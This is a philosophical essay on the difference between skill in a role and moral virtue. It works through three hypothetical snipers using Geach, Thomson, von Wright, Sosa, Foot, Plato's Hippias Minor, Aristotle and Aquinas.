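# Skill in a role and moral virtue: the example of the good sniper

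## The sniper example and the terms it needs

Being good at something is different from being a good person, and moral philosophers have long tried to say exactly how. A surgeon, a chess player or a burglar can be excellent at what they do whether or not they are honest, kind or just. The sniper is a stark example because his skill is killing people from a distance. Someone who calls him a good sniper is normally praising his aim, patience and ability to stay hidden, and few listeners would take it as praise of his character.

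That is enough for everyday purposes, but Plato, Aristotle and many later philosophers explained what a good person is by comparing people with good tools, good animals and good craftsmen. If the comparison holds, the sniper's excellence has something in common with the just person's, and we need to explain what they share and how they differ. It is also unclear how much we can infer about the rest of a person's character from their work if that work consists of a single task.

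### Three snipers

The bare phrase "a good sniper" leaves out nearly everything that matters morally, so it helps to fill in the story in three ways.

The soldier serves in the army of a state that is fighting a lawful war. His superiors choose his targets under rules that allow only enemy combatants who have not surrendered and are not too badly wounded to fight. He fires only at those targets.

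The contract killer fires at anyone a client will pay him to kill, whether a business rival, a witness or a husband. He asks about distances, daily routines and the fee.

The sniper who holds fire serves in the same army as the soldier, under the same rules. He has in his sights an enemy commander who is on his list and whose death would help the mission. The commander is carrying a small child, and the bullet would go through both of them. The sniper does not fire. Suppose that firing would have been wrong. A reader who thinks the commander's death would have justified the child's can change the details, since the example only needs a shot that would help the mission and that the sniper ought not to take.

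Suppose also that the three men shoot equally well. They hit equally often at eight hundred metres in a crosswind, and they can lie still equally long. Any difference between them is therefore not one of marksmanship. The third man hit nothing that morning, but no instructor who knew the reason would mark down his shooting.

Some soldiers would object to this set-up. Bell's *Representing the Moral Warrior* opens with a quotation from General Sir John Hackett, who held that a bad man cannot be a good sailor, soldier or airman. If Hackett was right, the contract killer could never be a good soldier. But bad men can plainly hit a target at eight hundred metres, which is a much smaller accomplishment than being a good soldier. Soldiering involves a great deal besides shooting, such as keeping faith with comrades and obeying orders under strain.

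Dougherty (2020), in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, takes up a similar point that the philosopher Gary Watson made about tennis. Someone can be "good at" tennis without being a good tennis player overall, because a good tennis player is also committed to the game and responds to its particular demands. A role is a social position with its own tasks, permissions and standards. So "good sniper" can mean at least three things: a man who is good at shooting, a man who fills the role of sniper well, or a good man who happens to be a sniper. The three men are equal only in the first sense.

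### Skill, virtue and practical wisdom

A skill is a learned ability to succeed reliably at a kind of task. *Virtues for AI*, the philosopher Jakob Ohlhorst's survey of theories of virtue for people who design artificial agents, discusses archery, which is close to the sniper's case. It describes skilful archery as the competence to hit a target reliably when one tries and the circumstances are right. Because this competence concerns what happens when a person tries, it doesn't determine how often he will try or at whom he will aim.

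Skills also differ in what they are for. *Of Archery and Virtue* (Klein 2014) starts from Aristotle's distinction, at the opening of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, between ends that are activities and ends that are products. A man on a shooting range may shoot for the sake of shooting. A soldier and a contract killer both want a hit, but the soldier wants it to help fight a lawful war and the killer wants it to earn a fee. Here, "purpose-relative excellence" means being good at, or good for, a given purpose, whatever that purpose is worth. The term is broader than "skill" because it also applies to things that cannot learn, such as a knife that is good for cutting.

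A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way if the occasion arises, whether or not it ever does. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits in its box. A man may be disposed to return lost wallets and never find one.

A virtue is a settled trait of acting, feeling and judging well that makes its possessor a better person. It is a disposition that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), "goes all the way down", unlike a habit such as drinking tea. It covers what a person notices, expects, values and desires as well as what he does. The entry's standard example is honesty. A shopkeeper who deals honestly because he fears getting caught does not have the virtue, since his reason for not cheating isn't that it would be dishonest. An honest person treats "that would be a lie" as a strong reason by itself. Her honesty also shows when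 she isn't deciding whether to lie, for instance in the friends she chooses and the stories she doesn't find funny.

If a virtue reaches into so many parts of a person's life, one action is poor evidence for it. So is a long series of similar actions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, particularly when the observer does not know the agent's reasons. The third sniper may have held fire because the child's death would have been a terrible thing to cause, or because he feared a court martial, and someone watching him could not tell which.

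Virtue also comes in degrees. Virtue ethicists follow Aristotle in distinguishing the fully virtuous person, who does the right thing without a struggle, from the merely continent person, who has to overcome a desire to do otherwise. Whether a struggle counts against someone depends on its source. If holding fire means another freezing night in the open near enemy patrols, the sniper's circumstances make restraint hard, and he deserves more admiration for it. If restraint is hard because he cares very little whether children die, the difficulty comes from a flaw in his character, and holding fire anyway brings him only part of the way to virtue.

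The remaining term is practical wisdom, which is good judgement about which ends to pursue and what they require in a particular situation. It is roughly what a morally mature adult has and a well-meaning teenager lacks. The teenager's good intentions go wrong because he does not yet know enough about people to see what will help and what will hurt. Practical wisdom also includes the ability to see when one feature of a situation matters more than the others, or is the only one that matters. A marksman has a narrower version of this ability. He knows that the wind matters and the colour of the commander's coat does not, but he judges these features by their bearing on the hit. By that standard, a child in the line of fire hardly matters. A practically wise man would see that the child matters more than the shot, and would stop calculating the wind.

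Aristotle's definition of moral virtue includes practical wisdom. In the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in F. H. Peters's translation, he defines moral virtue as a trained habit of choosing the mean, the amount that is neither too much nor too little for the persons concerned, as a prudent man would determine it. One cannot find this mean by arithmetic. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, the trainer does not automatically prescribe six, which might be too little for the champion wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Likewise, feeling fear, anger and pity well means feeling them at the right times, towards the right persons and in the right fashion.

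Aristotle adds a few lines later that some actions, including murder, have names that already imply badness, so there is no right person to murder and no right occasion for it. The "right person" in the definition is therefore never just the person whom some purpose picks out. A contract killer does not meet the definition, because the time, person and method he carefully chooses are right only relative to his purpose.

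### One Greek word for knives and people

Part of the reason anyone needed to make this point is that the Greek word *aretē* means excellence, and Greek writers used it of tools, organs and animals as freely as of people. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that a thing's end is the work that nothing else could do, or do so well, and that whatever has an end also has its own excellence. His examples are a pruning-hook, the eye and the ear. Aristotle argues in the same way in *Moral Virtue*. He says that the excellence of the eye makes us see well, and that the excellence of a horse makes it good at running, carrying its rider and standing firm against a charge. He concludes that the excellence of a human being will be the trained habit that makes a person good and makes him perform his function (*ergon*), or characteristic work, well. Much of his case depends on the contested claim that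 human beings have a function in that sense.

Peters translates *aretē* as "virtue or excellence", which keeps both ideas, but many translations have only "virtue". English speakers now use that word mainly as moral praise for people, so a reader may well take "the virtue of a horse" in an old translation for a joke.

Some philosophers still prefer the wide usage. Ohlhorst defines virtues in the broadest sense as excellent dispositions, and alongside the moral ones he recognises "practical" virtues, which are dispositions to serve some goal or function excellently. His typical example is a knife, whose virtue is sharpness because a sharp knife cuts well. He also counts skilful archery as a practical virtue, and by that standard all three snipers, including the contract killer, have a virtue. Ohlhorst concedes that the category is somewhat controversial, since the values behind it are purely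 instrumental. He says that he is deliberately pluralist and will accept any trait that some available theory counts as a virtue. That policy is reasonable for a survey, but it gives no reason to think that sharpness and justice are the same sort of thing.

So if one person says that the contract killer has a virtue and another says he has none, they may not disagree, because the first is using the word as the Greeks used *aretē* and the second is using it to describe character. Much of the dispute over the good sniper disappears once the speakers say which sense they mean. The remaining question is whether a skill that is excellent for its purpose can also, by itself, make the person who has it morally better.

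### Two questions

The first of two questions the example raises is whether skill in a role counts as virtue. In the wide sense of "virtue" it trivially does, so the interesting question is whether it counts as moral virtue. The contract killer is a strong initial reason to think it doesn't. He shoots as well as the soldier, but it would be bizarre to give him even a little moral credit for that skill.

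The question remains open, though, because a number of philosophers hold that virtue is itself a skill. Dougherty divides participants in the debate, ancient and modern, into those who believe this and those who think virtue is only like a skill. Both sides largely agree that virtue and skill involve practical knowledge, can be taught to some degree, and take practice to acquire. Even if every virtue is a skill, it does not follow that every skill is a virtue, so a philosopher can consider kindness a skill and still deny that marksmanship has any moral worth.

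Dougherty argues that both sides make the wrong comparison. He compares the virtuous person to the good doctor, who is more than someone who is good at treating illnesses, and so shifts the focus from skills to roles. This leaves a difficult question about the contract killer, who may be punctual, discreet and devoted to his craft, and may believe he fills a role well.

The second question is whether an agent with one narrow job can have general ethical dispositions. A general ethical disposition is a disposition to respond well to moral considerations in any setting, including settings unrelated to the agent's assigned task. A narrow job, or narrow deployment, means the agent only ever receives one kind of task. A sniper who spent his whole adult life behind a rifle would be an extreme case.

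Whether sniping is a virtue and whether a sniper is virtuous are separate questions, but people move from the first to the second without noticing. They reason roughly that sniping is not a virtue and sniping is all this man does, so there is no virtue in him. This doesn't follow, because the premises are about what he does and the conclusion is about his character. Even if marksmanship has no moral worth at all, the soldier may still be a just and generous man whose work seldom gives him the chance to show it. He may also be someone who would shoot anybody his superiors named. His record of permitted shots and his good aim are consistent with either character.

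The contract killer's aim is no better evidence of his moral character than the soldier's. But he is willing to kill people for money when he has no right to kill them, and that is strong evidence that he lacks a general disposition to respond well to moral reasons. The narrowness of his job has little to do with this, since the soldier's job is just as narrow.

Marksmanship gave the third sniper no reason to hold fire, since by its standards the shot was a good one. If he held fire for the child's sake, he was responding to a moral consideration in a job that trained him to attend to other things. So a narrow job does not prevent such responses. But his may not extend to other people or settings. He might be tender towards children and indifferent to prisoners, or scrupulous on duty and cruel at home.

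Answering yes to the first question would leave the second just as open. Even if marksmanship were a moral virtue of some limited kind, we would still have to ask whether a good marksman paid his debts or told his wife the truth.

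## What "good" means when it is tied to a purpose

When people praise a man's shooting, they don't consider his debts or his marriage, partly because of how the word "good" works. In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach distinguished adjectives that can be separated from their nouns, such as "red", from those that cannot, such as "big". A red car is red and is a car, and two people could find this out separately, one by seeing something red in the distance and the other, colour-blind but with sharper eyes, by seeing that it is a car. But if a big flea were simply a flea and big, then every big flea would be a big animal, since fleas are animals.

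Geach calls words like "red" predicative and words like "big" attributive, and he claims that "good" and "bad" are always attributive. Two observers could not learn that a distant object is a good car by having one report that it is good and the other that it is a car, because no one can know what would make the object good without knowing what it is.

### Why a good sniper need not be a good father

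The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Normativity* (2008), sets the point out as a proof, using a tennis player who also plays chess. Her target is G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 as if goodness were one property that all good things share. Suppose that the soldier from the first example is a good sniper and also has children. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Assume that being a good so-and-so is just being good and being a so-and-so.
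2. The soldier is a good sniper. By the assumption, he is good and he is a sniper.
3. He is also a father.
4. So he is good and he is a father.
5. By the assumption again, he is a good father.

The soldier may shoot superbly but not have written to his children for years. In that case he is a good sniper and a father, but step 5 is false. The reasoning between the steps is valid, so the assumption in step 1 must be false. If we replace "good" with "left-handed", the same steps lead to a true conclusion, since a left-handed sniper who has children is a left-handed father.

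When people say "he's good" without adding a noun, the listener has to supply one. Geach imagines someone in a country house who overhears that "Seggie" is good. If Seggie is a man, this would ordinarily mean he is a good man, but in the right company it might mean he is a good deer-stalker. In Thomson's example, Alfred is good when his friends are picking a tennis team and bad when they are picking a chess team. Likewise, an officer choosing men for a mission and a widow choosing a guardian for her children could both ask whether the same soldier is good and get opposite answers, both of them true.

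Geach thinks "good" has a single meaning, unlike "bank", even though no one description fits all good things. He compares it to "the square of". That phrase also has a single meaning, and every number has a definite square, but there is no single number by which we can multiply every number to get its square. Similarly, once we know that we are talking about knives or stomachs, there is a fact about which ones are good.

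He also rejects the view, common at Oxford when he was writing, that calling something good is mainly a way of recommending it. Someone who calls a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat is not normally recommending him, though a commando leader with a special job to fill might be doing so. So we can call the contract killer a good sniper without scare quotes and without approving of him.

Geach's word "always" is harder to defend. Someone can call the killer's rifle an excellent rifle and add that it is a bad thing that he owns it, and she doesn't seem to mean that his owning it is bad of its kind. Geach would reply that "thing" and "event" are too empty to set any standard. He says Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but that it is senseless to ask whether it was simply a good or bad event.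 That seems too strict, since most people understand what it means to say that it is bad when children die in wars. But the proof about the father doesn't depend on the strict view, only on "good" working like "big" in phrases such as "good sniper".

### Serving a purpose, being good at something, and having a virtue

In *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright catalogued the uses of "good". Two of his categories cover most of purpose-relative excellence. Things that serve a purpose well, such as knives and watches, have instrumental goodness. People who are good at an activity, such as runners and orators, have technical goodness. He puts the good soldier on the border between the two.

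His chapter *Instrumental and Technical Goodness* explains how such a border can arise. A chess-player's excellence is purely technical, because nothing outside chess determines how good he is. Doctors, however, exist to cure the sick, and we ultimately measure their skill by how well it serves that purpose. A competition marksman resembles the chess-player, because he is judged only by the holes in the target. An army sniper is closer to the doctor, since his commanders employ him for what his hits achieve. Clients hire a contract killer for the same reason, so he can have both technical and instrumental goodness.

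Von Wright also distinguishes "poor" from "bad". A deaf watch-dog is a poor watch-dog, while one that hears every stranger but bites the family is a bad watch-dog, because it does harm beyond its task. He finds no such distinction for skilled people. If running ruins a man's health, we do not call him a bad runner for it. By the same reasoning, the grief of the victims' families does not make the contract killer a bad sniper, so anyone who wants to condemn him has to condemn him as something other than a sniper.

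Virtue falls outside both headings. In his chapter *Virtue*, von Wright argues that each skill belongs to an activity and that no virtue does. A man who is asked what he is doing and answers "I am being courageous" may be telling the truth, but we still don't know what he is doing. Brave people don't share an activity that they are good at in the way that chess players are good at chess. We also can't identify brave acts by their results. Killing a tiger and jumping into cold water can both take courage, but a man may also kill a tiger without any. The same is true of holding fire, as the third sniper's case showed.

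On this account, a virtuous person has learned to keep a particular passion from clouding his judgement about what will help and what will harm. A brave man has learned to do this with fear. Everyone needs some of this self-mastery to live well, but a person can live well without learning any particular trade. Von Wright suspects that the broad meaning of the word *aretē* misled Aristotle into thinking virtues are more like skills than they are.

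In *Von Wright on Virtue* (2002), the British philosopher Philippa Foot objects that tying skills to activities instead of ends does not separate them from virtues. She thinks Aristotle and Aquinas did better by pointing out that people can deliberately leave a skill unused. She also objects that if every virtue masters a passion, justice is not a virtue. Von Wright himself had doubted whether justice fitted his pattern. This gap is serious in the case of the contract killer, because he may completely control his fear and temper, and the virtue he most obviously lacks is justice.

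Von Wright and Geach also disagree about acts. Geach observes that a tennis stroke is a human act, but that a good tennis stroke need not be a good human act. Similarly, the contract killer's shot can be a good shot without being a good human act. But Geach hoped that "human act" would supply a standard, as "tennis stroke" does. In *Good and Action*, another chapter of his book, von Wright denies that acts can be excellent simply as acts, the way knives can be excellent as knives. He explains moral goodness through benefit and harm to the beings whom an act affects. On his view, the killing is wrong because of the harm to the victim, which we can't discover from the meaning of the word "act".

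### A perfect shot by a contract killer

Technical goodness belongs to an agent, but we also judge single performances, and a good marksman can have a bad day. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), a book about knowledge, the philosopher Ernest Sosa proposed three tests for a performance, using an archer's shot as his example. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill.

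The third test is needed because a shot can pass the first two and still hit the target by luck. Suppose an archer shoots with great skill, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back into the bull's-eye. The shot was accurate and adroit, but it was not apt, because the archer's skill does not explain the hit. Sosa thinks belief works in a similar way. A person may reason well and still arrive at a true belief by luck, and such a belief is not knowledge.

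A contract killer can pass all three of Sosa's tests. He estimates the range, allows for the crosswind, waits for a pause between gusts and kills the man he was paid to kill. The bullet hits its target, the shot shows skill, and the skill explains the hit. A soldier who made the same shot at an enemy officer would get the same three results. The tests don't evaluate the aim of a performance, so they don't distinguish the murder from the soldier's shot.

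Sosa was aware of this, and in the same book he describes areas of criticism where we can judge how good something is of its kind without asking whether anything of that kind is worth having. He imagines an expert on guns who comes to find their use abhorrent and no longer sees any real value in a good shot, but who may still judge shots better than anyone else. So an apt shot is good as a shot, and Sosa does not claim that it is good in any other way.

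In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), Sosa added a level of assessment for the choice of shots. A hunter may make an apt shot that she should not have attempted, because the light was failing and she would usually have missed. She may also hold back from a shot that she should have taken. Sosa is assessing how well the hunter handles the risk of failure. This does not cover the sniper who held fire, because the chance of a hit was excellent and the child was a reason not to shoot that was unrelated to that chance.

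### Does "human being" set a standard?

If "good" depends on a noun, perhaps the moral standard comes from a noun that fits everybody, such as "human being". Thomson calls a kind "goodness-fixing" when what it is to be a member of the kind settles what a member must be like to be good as one. The blog post *Summarizing a Half of Judith Jarvis Thomson's Normativity* (2011) quotes examples from her book, including tennis players and physicians. A pebble may be good for skimming or for holding down papers, but it can't be good as a pebble. "Sniper" sets a standard, and so does "contract killer", which shows that a kind can be goodness-fixing without being worth belonging to. The remaining question is whether "human being" is goodness-fixing, like "physician", or not, like "pebble".

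Geach admits that it is much harder to get from "man" to "good man" than from "knife" to "good knife". He thinks the difficulty can be overcome, but he doesn't overcome it in his paper. He does give a reason to care what makes a human act good. Only someone playing chess needs a good chess move, but everyone has to choose how to act, so nobody can ignore being told that an act is a bad human act as he might ignore being told that a move is bad chess. This is a real difference between being human and being a sniper, which a man can give up, but it doesn't establish which human acts are good.

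Plato and Aristotle thought they could say, and both argued from function. At the end of the first book of the *Republic*, Socrates turns from tools and organs to the soul. He says its work is to take charge, deliberate and, above all, live, and that it can do this work well only if it has its proper excellence. His opponent Thrasymachus has already conceded that justice is the soul's excellence and injustice its defect. So the just soul will live well, and since whoever lives well is happy, the just man is happy and the unjust man wretched.

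The argument depends heavily on that concession. Thrasymachus had begun by praising injustice, and he conceded the point only after a series of questions that many readers have found slippery. Without the concession, Socrates has shown only that a soul needs some excellence to do its work well, and a contract killer could claim that his cool head and firm will are enough. The phrase "live well" also shifts in meaning between managing one's life competently and having a life worth wanting. Socrates ends the book dissatisfied, saying that he rushed on to ask whether justice is beneficial before he had found out what it is.

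Aristotle takes more care over what the human function might be. In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he asks whether a carpenter and a shoemaker can have a function while a human being has none, and whether an eye, a hand and a foot can have one while the whole person does not. He then looks for the human function by elimination. It cannot be growth and nourishment, because plants share those, or perception, because horses and oxen share that. That leaves an active life of the part of us that has reason. A harpist and a good harpist have the same function, which is to play the harp, and the good one plays it well. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with excellence, and over a complete life, because one good day does not make a person happy.

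The opening questions prove very little. A carpenter has a function because people set up the trade to get certain things made, and an eye has one because it serves the animal whose eye it is. Neither explanation applies to a whole human being unless somebody made us for a purpose or we serve some larger creature. Von Wright says that nothing counts as a hammer unless it can drive in nails. But a newborn baby is fully human even though it cannot reason.

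Aristotle's defenders can reply that *ergon* can mean the activity that makes up a creature's characteristic way of living, rather than a purpose, and it is reasonable to say that human beings, unlike oxen, live by thinking about what to do. On this reading, the claim that we have a function is modest and probably true. But eliminating what we share with other creatures is still a doubtful way to find out what that function is. In *Morality* (1972), the British philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that human beings are also alone in making fire, despoiling the environment and killing things for fun. If what sets us apart determines our function, Aristotle's defenders have to explain why that function includes reasoning but not killing for fun.

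Even if reasoning is the human function, as Aristotle holds, it is not obvious that a person who reasons well is morally good. A skilled contract killer gathers evidence, weighs risks, resists the temptation to fire too early and rarely makes a mistake. An Aristotelian will answer that he reasons well only about means. Reasoning well as a human being includes practical wisdom, which also judges ends, and a man who thinks a fee is worth a stranger's life has judged an end very badly.

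I find nothing wrong with that verdict, but it doesn't come from the idea of a reasoning animal.

The verdict depends on already knowing from ethics that a stranger's life matters more than a fee. According to the function argument, a good human being reasons well about how to live, but the argument doesn't establish what someone who reasons well would conclude.

### Foot's reply and the trouble with wolves

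Foot tried to close this gap in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She accepted Geach's point that "good" depends on a noun, and looked for the standard for a living thing in how its kind lives. Oaks need deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats its share of the kill but takes no part in the hunt has something wrong with it. Nobody designed oaks or wolves for a purpose, and we don't need to want anything from them to make these judgements.

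The lazy wolf matters most for the comparison with people. It may be better fed and less often injured than the others, but it is still defective as a wolf, because wolves live by hunting together. So Foot can call a creature defective without showing that its defect makes it worse off. She argues that human beings similarly depend on one another to keep promises, since we often need to rely on people we cannot force or watch. A man who breaks his word whenever it suits him is defective as a human being, even if he prospers, just as the lazy wolf is defective as a wolf. The contract killer would be a plainer case, because people cannot live together if anyone with enough money can have others killed.

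Foot's approach also explains why marksmanship doesn't earn the same praise: a community can live well without anyone who can hit a target at eight hundred metres, but not without trust. Unlike Socrates, she does not promise that the just will be happy. She discusses letters that opponents of the Nazis wrote before their execution, and allows that in one sense they sacrificed their happiness by refusing to go along, though in another sense they did not.

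The main objection is that nature may not supply the standard Foot wants. Scott Woodcock put it as a dilemma in *Philippa Foot's Virtue Ethics Has an Achilles' Heel* (2006). If we base the standard on the facts about how human beings live, it may count plainly wrong acts as good. If we adjust the facts to avoid this, we are using a moral standard we already had. Suppose that human groups had usually flourished by raiding their neighbours and sharing the spoils. A man who stayed at home out of pity for the neighbours would then look much like the lazy wolf. Foot would surely say he is the better man, but she would have to explain how she learned this from the natural history of human beings.

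Part of her answer is that human good is more than survival and reproduction. She says that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but that choosing not to have them need not be. This sensible reply blocks the crudest versions of the objection. It also makes the comparison with oaks and wolves less helpful, because we can work out what is good for an oak without settling disputes about what makes a life worth living.

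Michael Thompson's *Apprehending Human Form* (2007) defends natural goodness by challenging an assumption behind the objection, that we must learn what human life is like purely by observation, as a naturalist learns about wolves. We are human ourselves, and if some of our knowledge of human life does not come from observation, a long record of raiding would not prove that a good human being raids. But a raider is human too, and he may say he knows from his own case that loyalty to the group comes before pity for strangers. Thompson's defence entitles the man who stayed at home to disagree, but it gives neither man an obvious way to show that the other is mistaken.

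## Where skill and virtue part: misuse, motive and choice of ends

We can compare the ways people go wrong in a skill with the ways they go wrong morally, even without a settled account of what makes someone a good human being. Plato does this in his short dialogue *Hippias Minor* (also translated as *Lesser Hippias*), where the comparison leads to a conclusion that neither speaker can accept.

### Missing on purpose

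Socrates is talking to Hippias, a travelling teacher who once went to the Olympic games wearing only things he had made himself. They disagree about whether people who do wrong deliberately are better or worse than people who do it by mistake. Hippias takes the ordinary view that deliberate wrongdoers are worse. He says that ignorance is an excuse and that the laws are much harder on people who do wrong deliberately.

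Socrates replies with a long list of skills. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is a better runner than one who can't go any faster. The same is true of a wrestler who lets himself be thrown and an archer who chooses to miss. A doctor who harms his patients on purpose knows more medicine than one who harms them by mistake.

Socrates then gets Hippias to agree that justice must be a power of the soul, a kind of knowledge, or both. On that assumption, the abler and wiser soul is the more just one. Such a soul does wrong only on purpose, just as a good archer misses only on purpose. Socrates concludes that the man who does wrong on purpose, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias says he cannot agree, and Socrates says he cannot agree with himself either.

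If this argument worked, the contract killer would be a better man than a nervous recruit who misjudges the wind and hits a bystander. The archery example is weaker than it looks, because anyone can miss on purpose, even a man who would have missed anyway. The archer is good because he could have hit the target. Hippias agrees only that the archer has the better mind for archery. Socrates has dropped "for archery" by the time he asks about our own minds, and Geach's point about "good" should make us suspicious of that change.

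But restoring the qualification solves only part of the puzzle. If justice is only an ability or a kind of knowledge, the deliberate wrongdoer has more of it than someone who does wrong by mistake, and it is hard to see why he would not be the more just man.

Some readers try to avoid the conclusion by pointing to the words "if there be such a man". *The Sage and the Sophist* summarises O'Brien's reading, that the words allude to a doctrine Plato discusses elsewhere, that nobody does wrong voluntarily. In that case there are no deliberate wrongdoers, and the conclusion is harmless. But then the contract killer must be ignorant of something important, perhaps of what killing does to his own soul, and would stop if he understood it. Stefou also defends the dialogue, in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, but argues that the just man refuses to do injustice because he does not want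 to. This is easier to believe, and it makes what a man wants part of his justice, which is easy to overlook when Socrates offers only power and knowledge as possible accounts of justice.

The same gap appears in the first book of the *Republic*, where Polemarchus suggests that justice is useful for keeping money safe. Socrates points out that whoever is best at warding off a disease is also best at causing one, and that the best guard of a camp is also best at stealing a march on the enemy. So if the just man is good at guarding money, he is also good at stealing it, and justice looks like a kind of thievery. Polemarchus is sure this is wrong but admits he no longer knows what he meant.

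A retired sniper who tells a president's bodyguards which rooftops to watch also knows which rooftop he would use himself. The bodyguards hire him for that knowledge, but they cannot tell from it whether he would use it against the president.

### Aristotle on mistakes, motives and targets

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle accepts what Socrates says about archers but denies that it applies to virtue. He says in the sixth book that in an art (any craft or skill, such as building or medicine), someone who errs willingly is preferable to someone who errs unwillingly, but in practical wisdom and the virtues he is worse. Aristotle concludes that practical wisdom is a virtue and not an art.

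Foot gives a modern version of this test in the title essay of *Virtues and Vices* (1978). A teacher who misspells a word on the blackboard to illustrate a common mistake can say "I did it deliberately", and nobody will think worse of his spelling, but someone accused of acting unjustly or uncharitably cannot clear himself by saying this.

A sniper can defend his marksmanship by saying that he missed on purpose, just as a teacher can defend his spelling by saying that he misspelled a word on purpose. If a soldier shoots wide to show a recruit what a crosswind does, his instructor has no reason to mark him down. If a contract killer misses because the intended victim has offered to pay him double, he is still a superb shot. But if either man kills a prisoner, having done it on purpose makes the act morally worse.

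Suppose an officer orders the third sniper to fire, and the sniper deliberately shoots a wall instead. The shot is an error in marksmanship but not in how he treats the child, so it counts against neither his aim nor his character. Before we apply Aristotle's test, we have to decide which standard the mistake violates.

Virtues of self-control are harder to classify. Stichter (2015), in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, discusses the philosopher Robert Roberts's claim that a man who is deliberately impatient may have acted badly but has not shown that he lacks patience, since he chose not to use it. Stichter answers that choosing not to be patient when morality requires patience is a failure of patience.

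They seem to have different things in mind. A contract killer who can lie still for nine hours has the power Roberts describes. If he screams at a waiter because he enjoys it, he still has that power, but few people would call him a patient man.

Aristotle also distinguishes skill from virtue by motive. In the second book, he says that someone who acts virtuously must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character. He thinks only the first of these, knowledge, matters for skill. The products of a craft have their worth in themselves, so it is enough if they turn out well. A bullet hole in the centre of a target, for example, is a good result whatever the marksman's motive.

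His reason depends on the difference between ends that are products and ends that are activities, which he treats as a difference between making and acting. Sniping is hard to classify because it seems to be both. A shot produces a hit, which an instructor can judge. But firing at a particular man at a particular moment is also something the sniper does to him, and that is what a court martial judges.

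The condition about motive matters most when two people do the same thing. In the sixth book, Aristotle notes that doing what the law requires does not make people just if they do it unwillingly, in ignorance or for some ulterior reason. The soldier fires only at lawful targets, but if he would fire at anyone when the military police were away, he does just acts without being a just man. Suppose a child wanders in front of the contract killer's target, and the killer waits until the child has gone because a dead child would bring more detectives. He has done what the third sniper did, equally knowingly and perhaps from an equally settled habit, and he falls short of virtue only in his reason for doing it.

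The third sniper meets the condition of acting "for its own sake" if he holds fire because the shot would kill the child, since that is what makes holding fire right. He does not need to be thinking about how noble his restraint is, and he would be slightly less admirable if he were.

We cannot tell from one morning whether he also has a firm character, since he might have fired if the commander's men had killed his closest friend the day before. Firmness is a less convincing mark of virtue than the other two conditions, because skill needs it too. As Dougherty points out, Aristotle himself illustrates the good person's steadiness in misfortune by comparing him to a general who makes the best use of the army he has and a shoemaker who makes the best shoe he can from the leather he is given.

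Aristotle's last answer is about misuse, and he puts it in an archer's terms. He describes cleverness as the ability to do what it takes to hit the mark we have set ourselves. Cleverness deserves praise if the mark is noble, but it is "mere smartness" if the mark is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the right mark, which Aristotle thinks only a good person can see. A clever bad man may even deliberate correctly, in the sense that his calculations get him what he was after, but what he gets is a great evil.

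Aristotle also suggests how a man can be accurate about means but wrong about ends. Pleasure and pain, he says, can destroy our judgement about what to do, but not our belief about what the angles of a triangle add up to. Similarly, years of large fees need not have affected the contract killer's estimates of wind and distance, but he has lost, or never had, the ability to see a stranger's life as a reason to turn down the job.

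The soldier is harder to classify because his superiors choose his targets, so his record is better evidence of their choice of ends than of his. We see the marksman himself reject a target only in the third case.

This account is circular because, according to Aristotle, goodness and practical wisdom each require the other. It gives little help to someone who wants to find out which ends are good and isn't sure whom to ask. The circularity is less troubling in a description of how people grow up, since a child can gradually develop both together.

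### Aquinas on ability and use

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas built a definition from these remarks in his *Summa Theologiae*. He says that a habit, his term for a settled quality, can be directed to good acts in two ways. Some habits give us only the ability to do something well. A person who has learned grammar can speak correctly, but his grammar does not make him do so. Other habits also lead us to use the ability well. A just person is both able and inclined to act justly.

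Only habits of the second sort make someone good without qualification, and Aquinas reserves the full sense of the word "virtue" for them. An art is a habit of the first sort. He says we praise a craftsman for the quality of his work, not for the will with which he does it.

Aquinas thinks that a right will is part of prudence, his term for practical wisdom, but not part of art. So a man can have a thoroughly bad will and lose nothing as a craftsman. This explains why a deliberate mistake counts against someone's prudence but not against his skill. Aquinas can't mean that a just person never acts unjustly, since he says elsewhere that a single sin does not destroy a virtue acquired by practice. But a just person has a standing inclination to use his justice, while a grammarian, merely as a grammarian, has no such inclination to use his grammar.

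Marksmanship enables all three snipers to hit their targets, but it does not ensure that any of them will use that ability well.

Aquinas still connects work with character, since he says that a craftsman needs justice to do his work faithfully. The soldier exercises justice when he checks his sights carefully because other men's lives depend on him, even on a day when no one would find out if he didn't. The contract killer may check his sights just as carefully, but he does it for the fee.

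### Is virtue itself a skill?

All of this depends on the idea that skill leaves out the will, which several contemporary philosophers think is a poor description of skilled people. Julia Annas defended the view that virtue is a skill in a 1995 article. Dougherty reads her book *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) as making the weaker claim that virtue is like a skill. The book compares virtue with skills that require both learning and what Annas calls the drive to aspire, which is a drive to understand why one does things in a certain way, to direct oneself, and to improve. Playing the piano requires this drive, unlike tying shoelaces. Just as a pupil who can only copy her teacher's fingering has not yet learned to play, a boy who shares his sweets only because his mother is watching has not yet learned to be generous.

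Dougherty objects that the best builder in the world might stop caring about getting better and still be the best. People may need a drive to improve in order to acquire a skill, but it doesn't follow that the drive is part of the skill. He thinks Stichter makes a similar mistake in his first argument, which draws on psychological research into expertise. According to that research, becoming an expert takes around ten thousand hours of deliberate practice, in which people work on particular weaknesses and seek feedback. Only someone with strong and lasting motivation will do this, and experts who stop practising get worse.

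That is plausible, and the contract killer must have spent many hours on the range. But he may have practiced for money, and his expertise probably transfers poorly to other skills and even less well to kindness.

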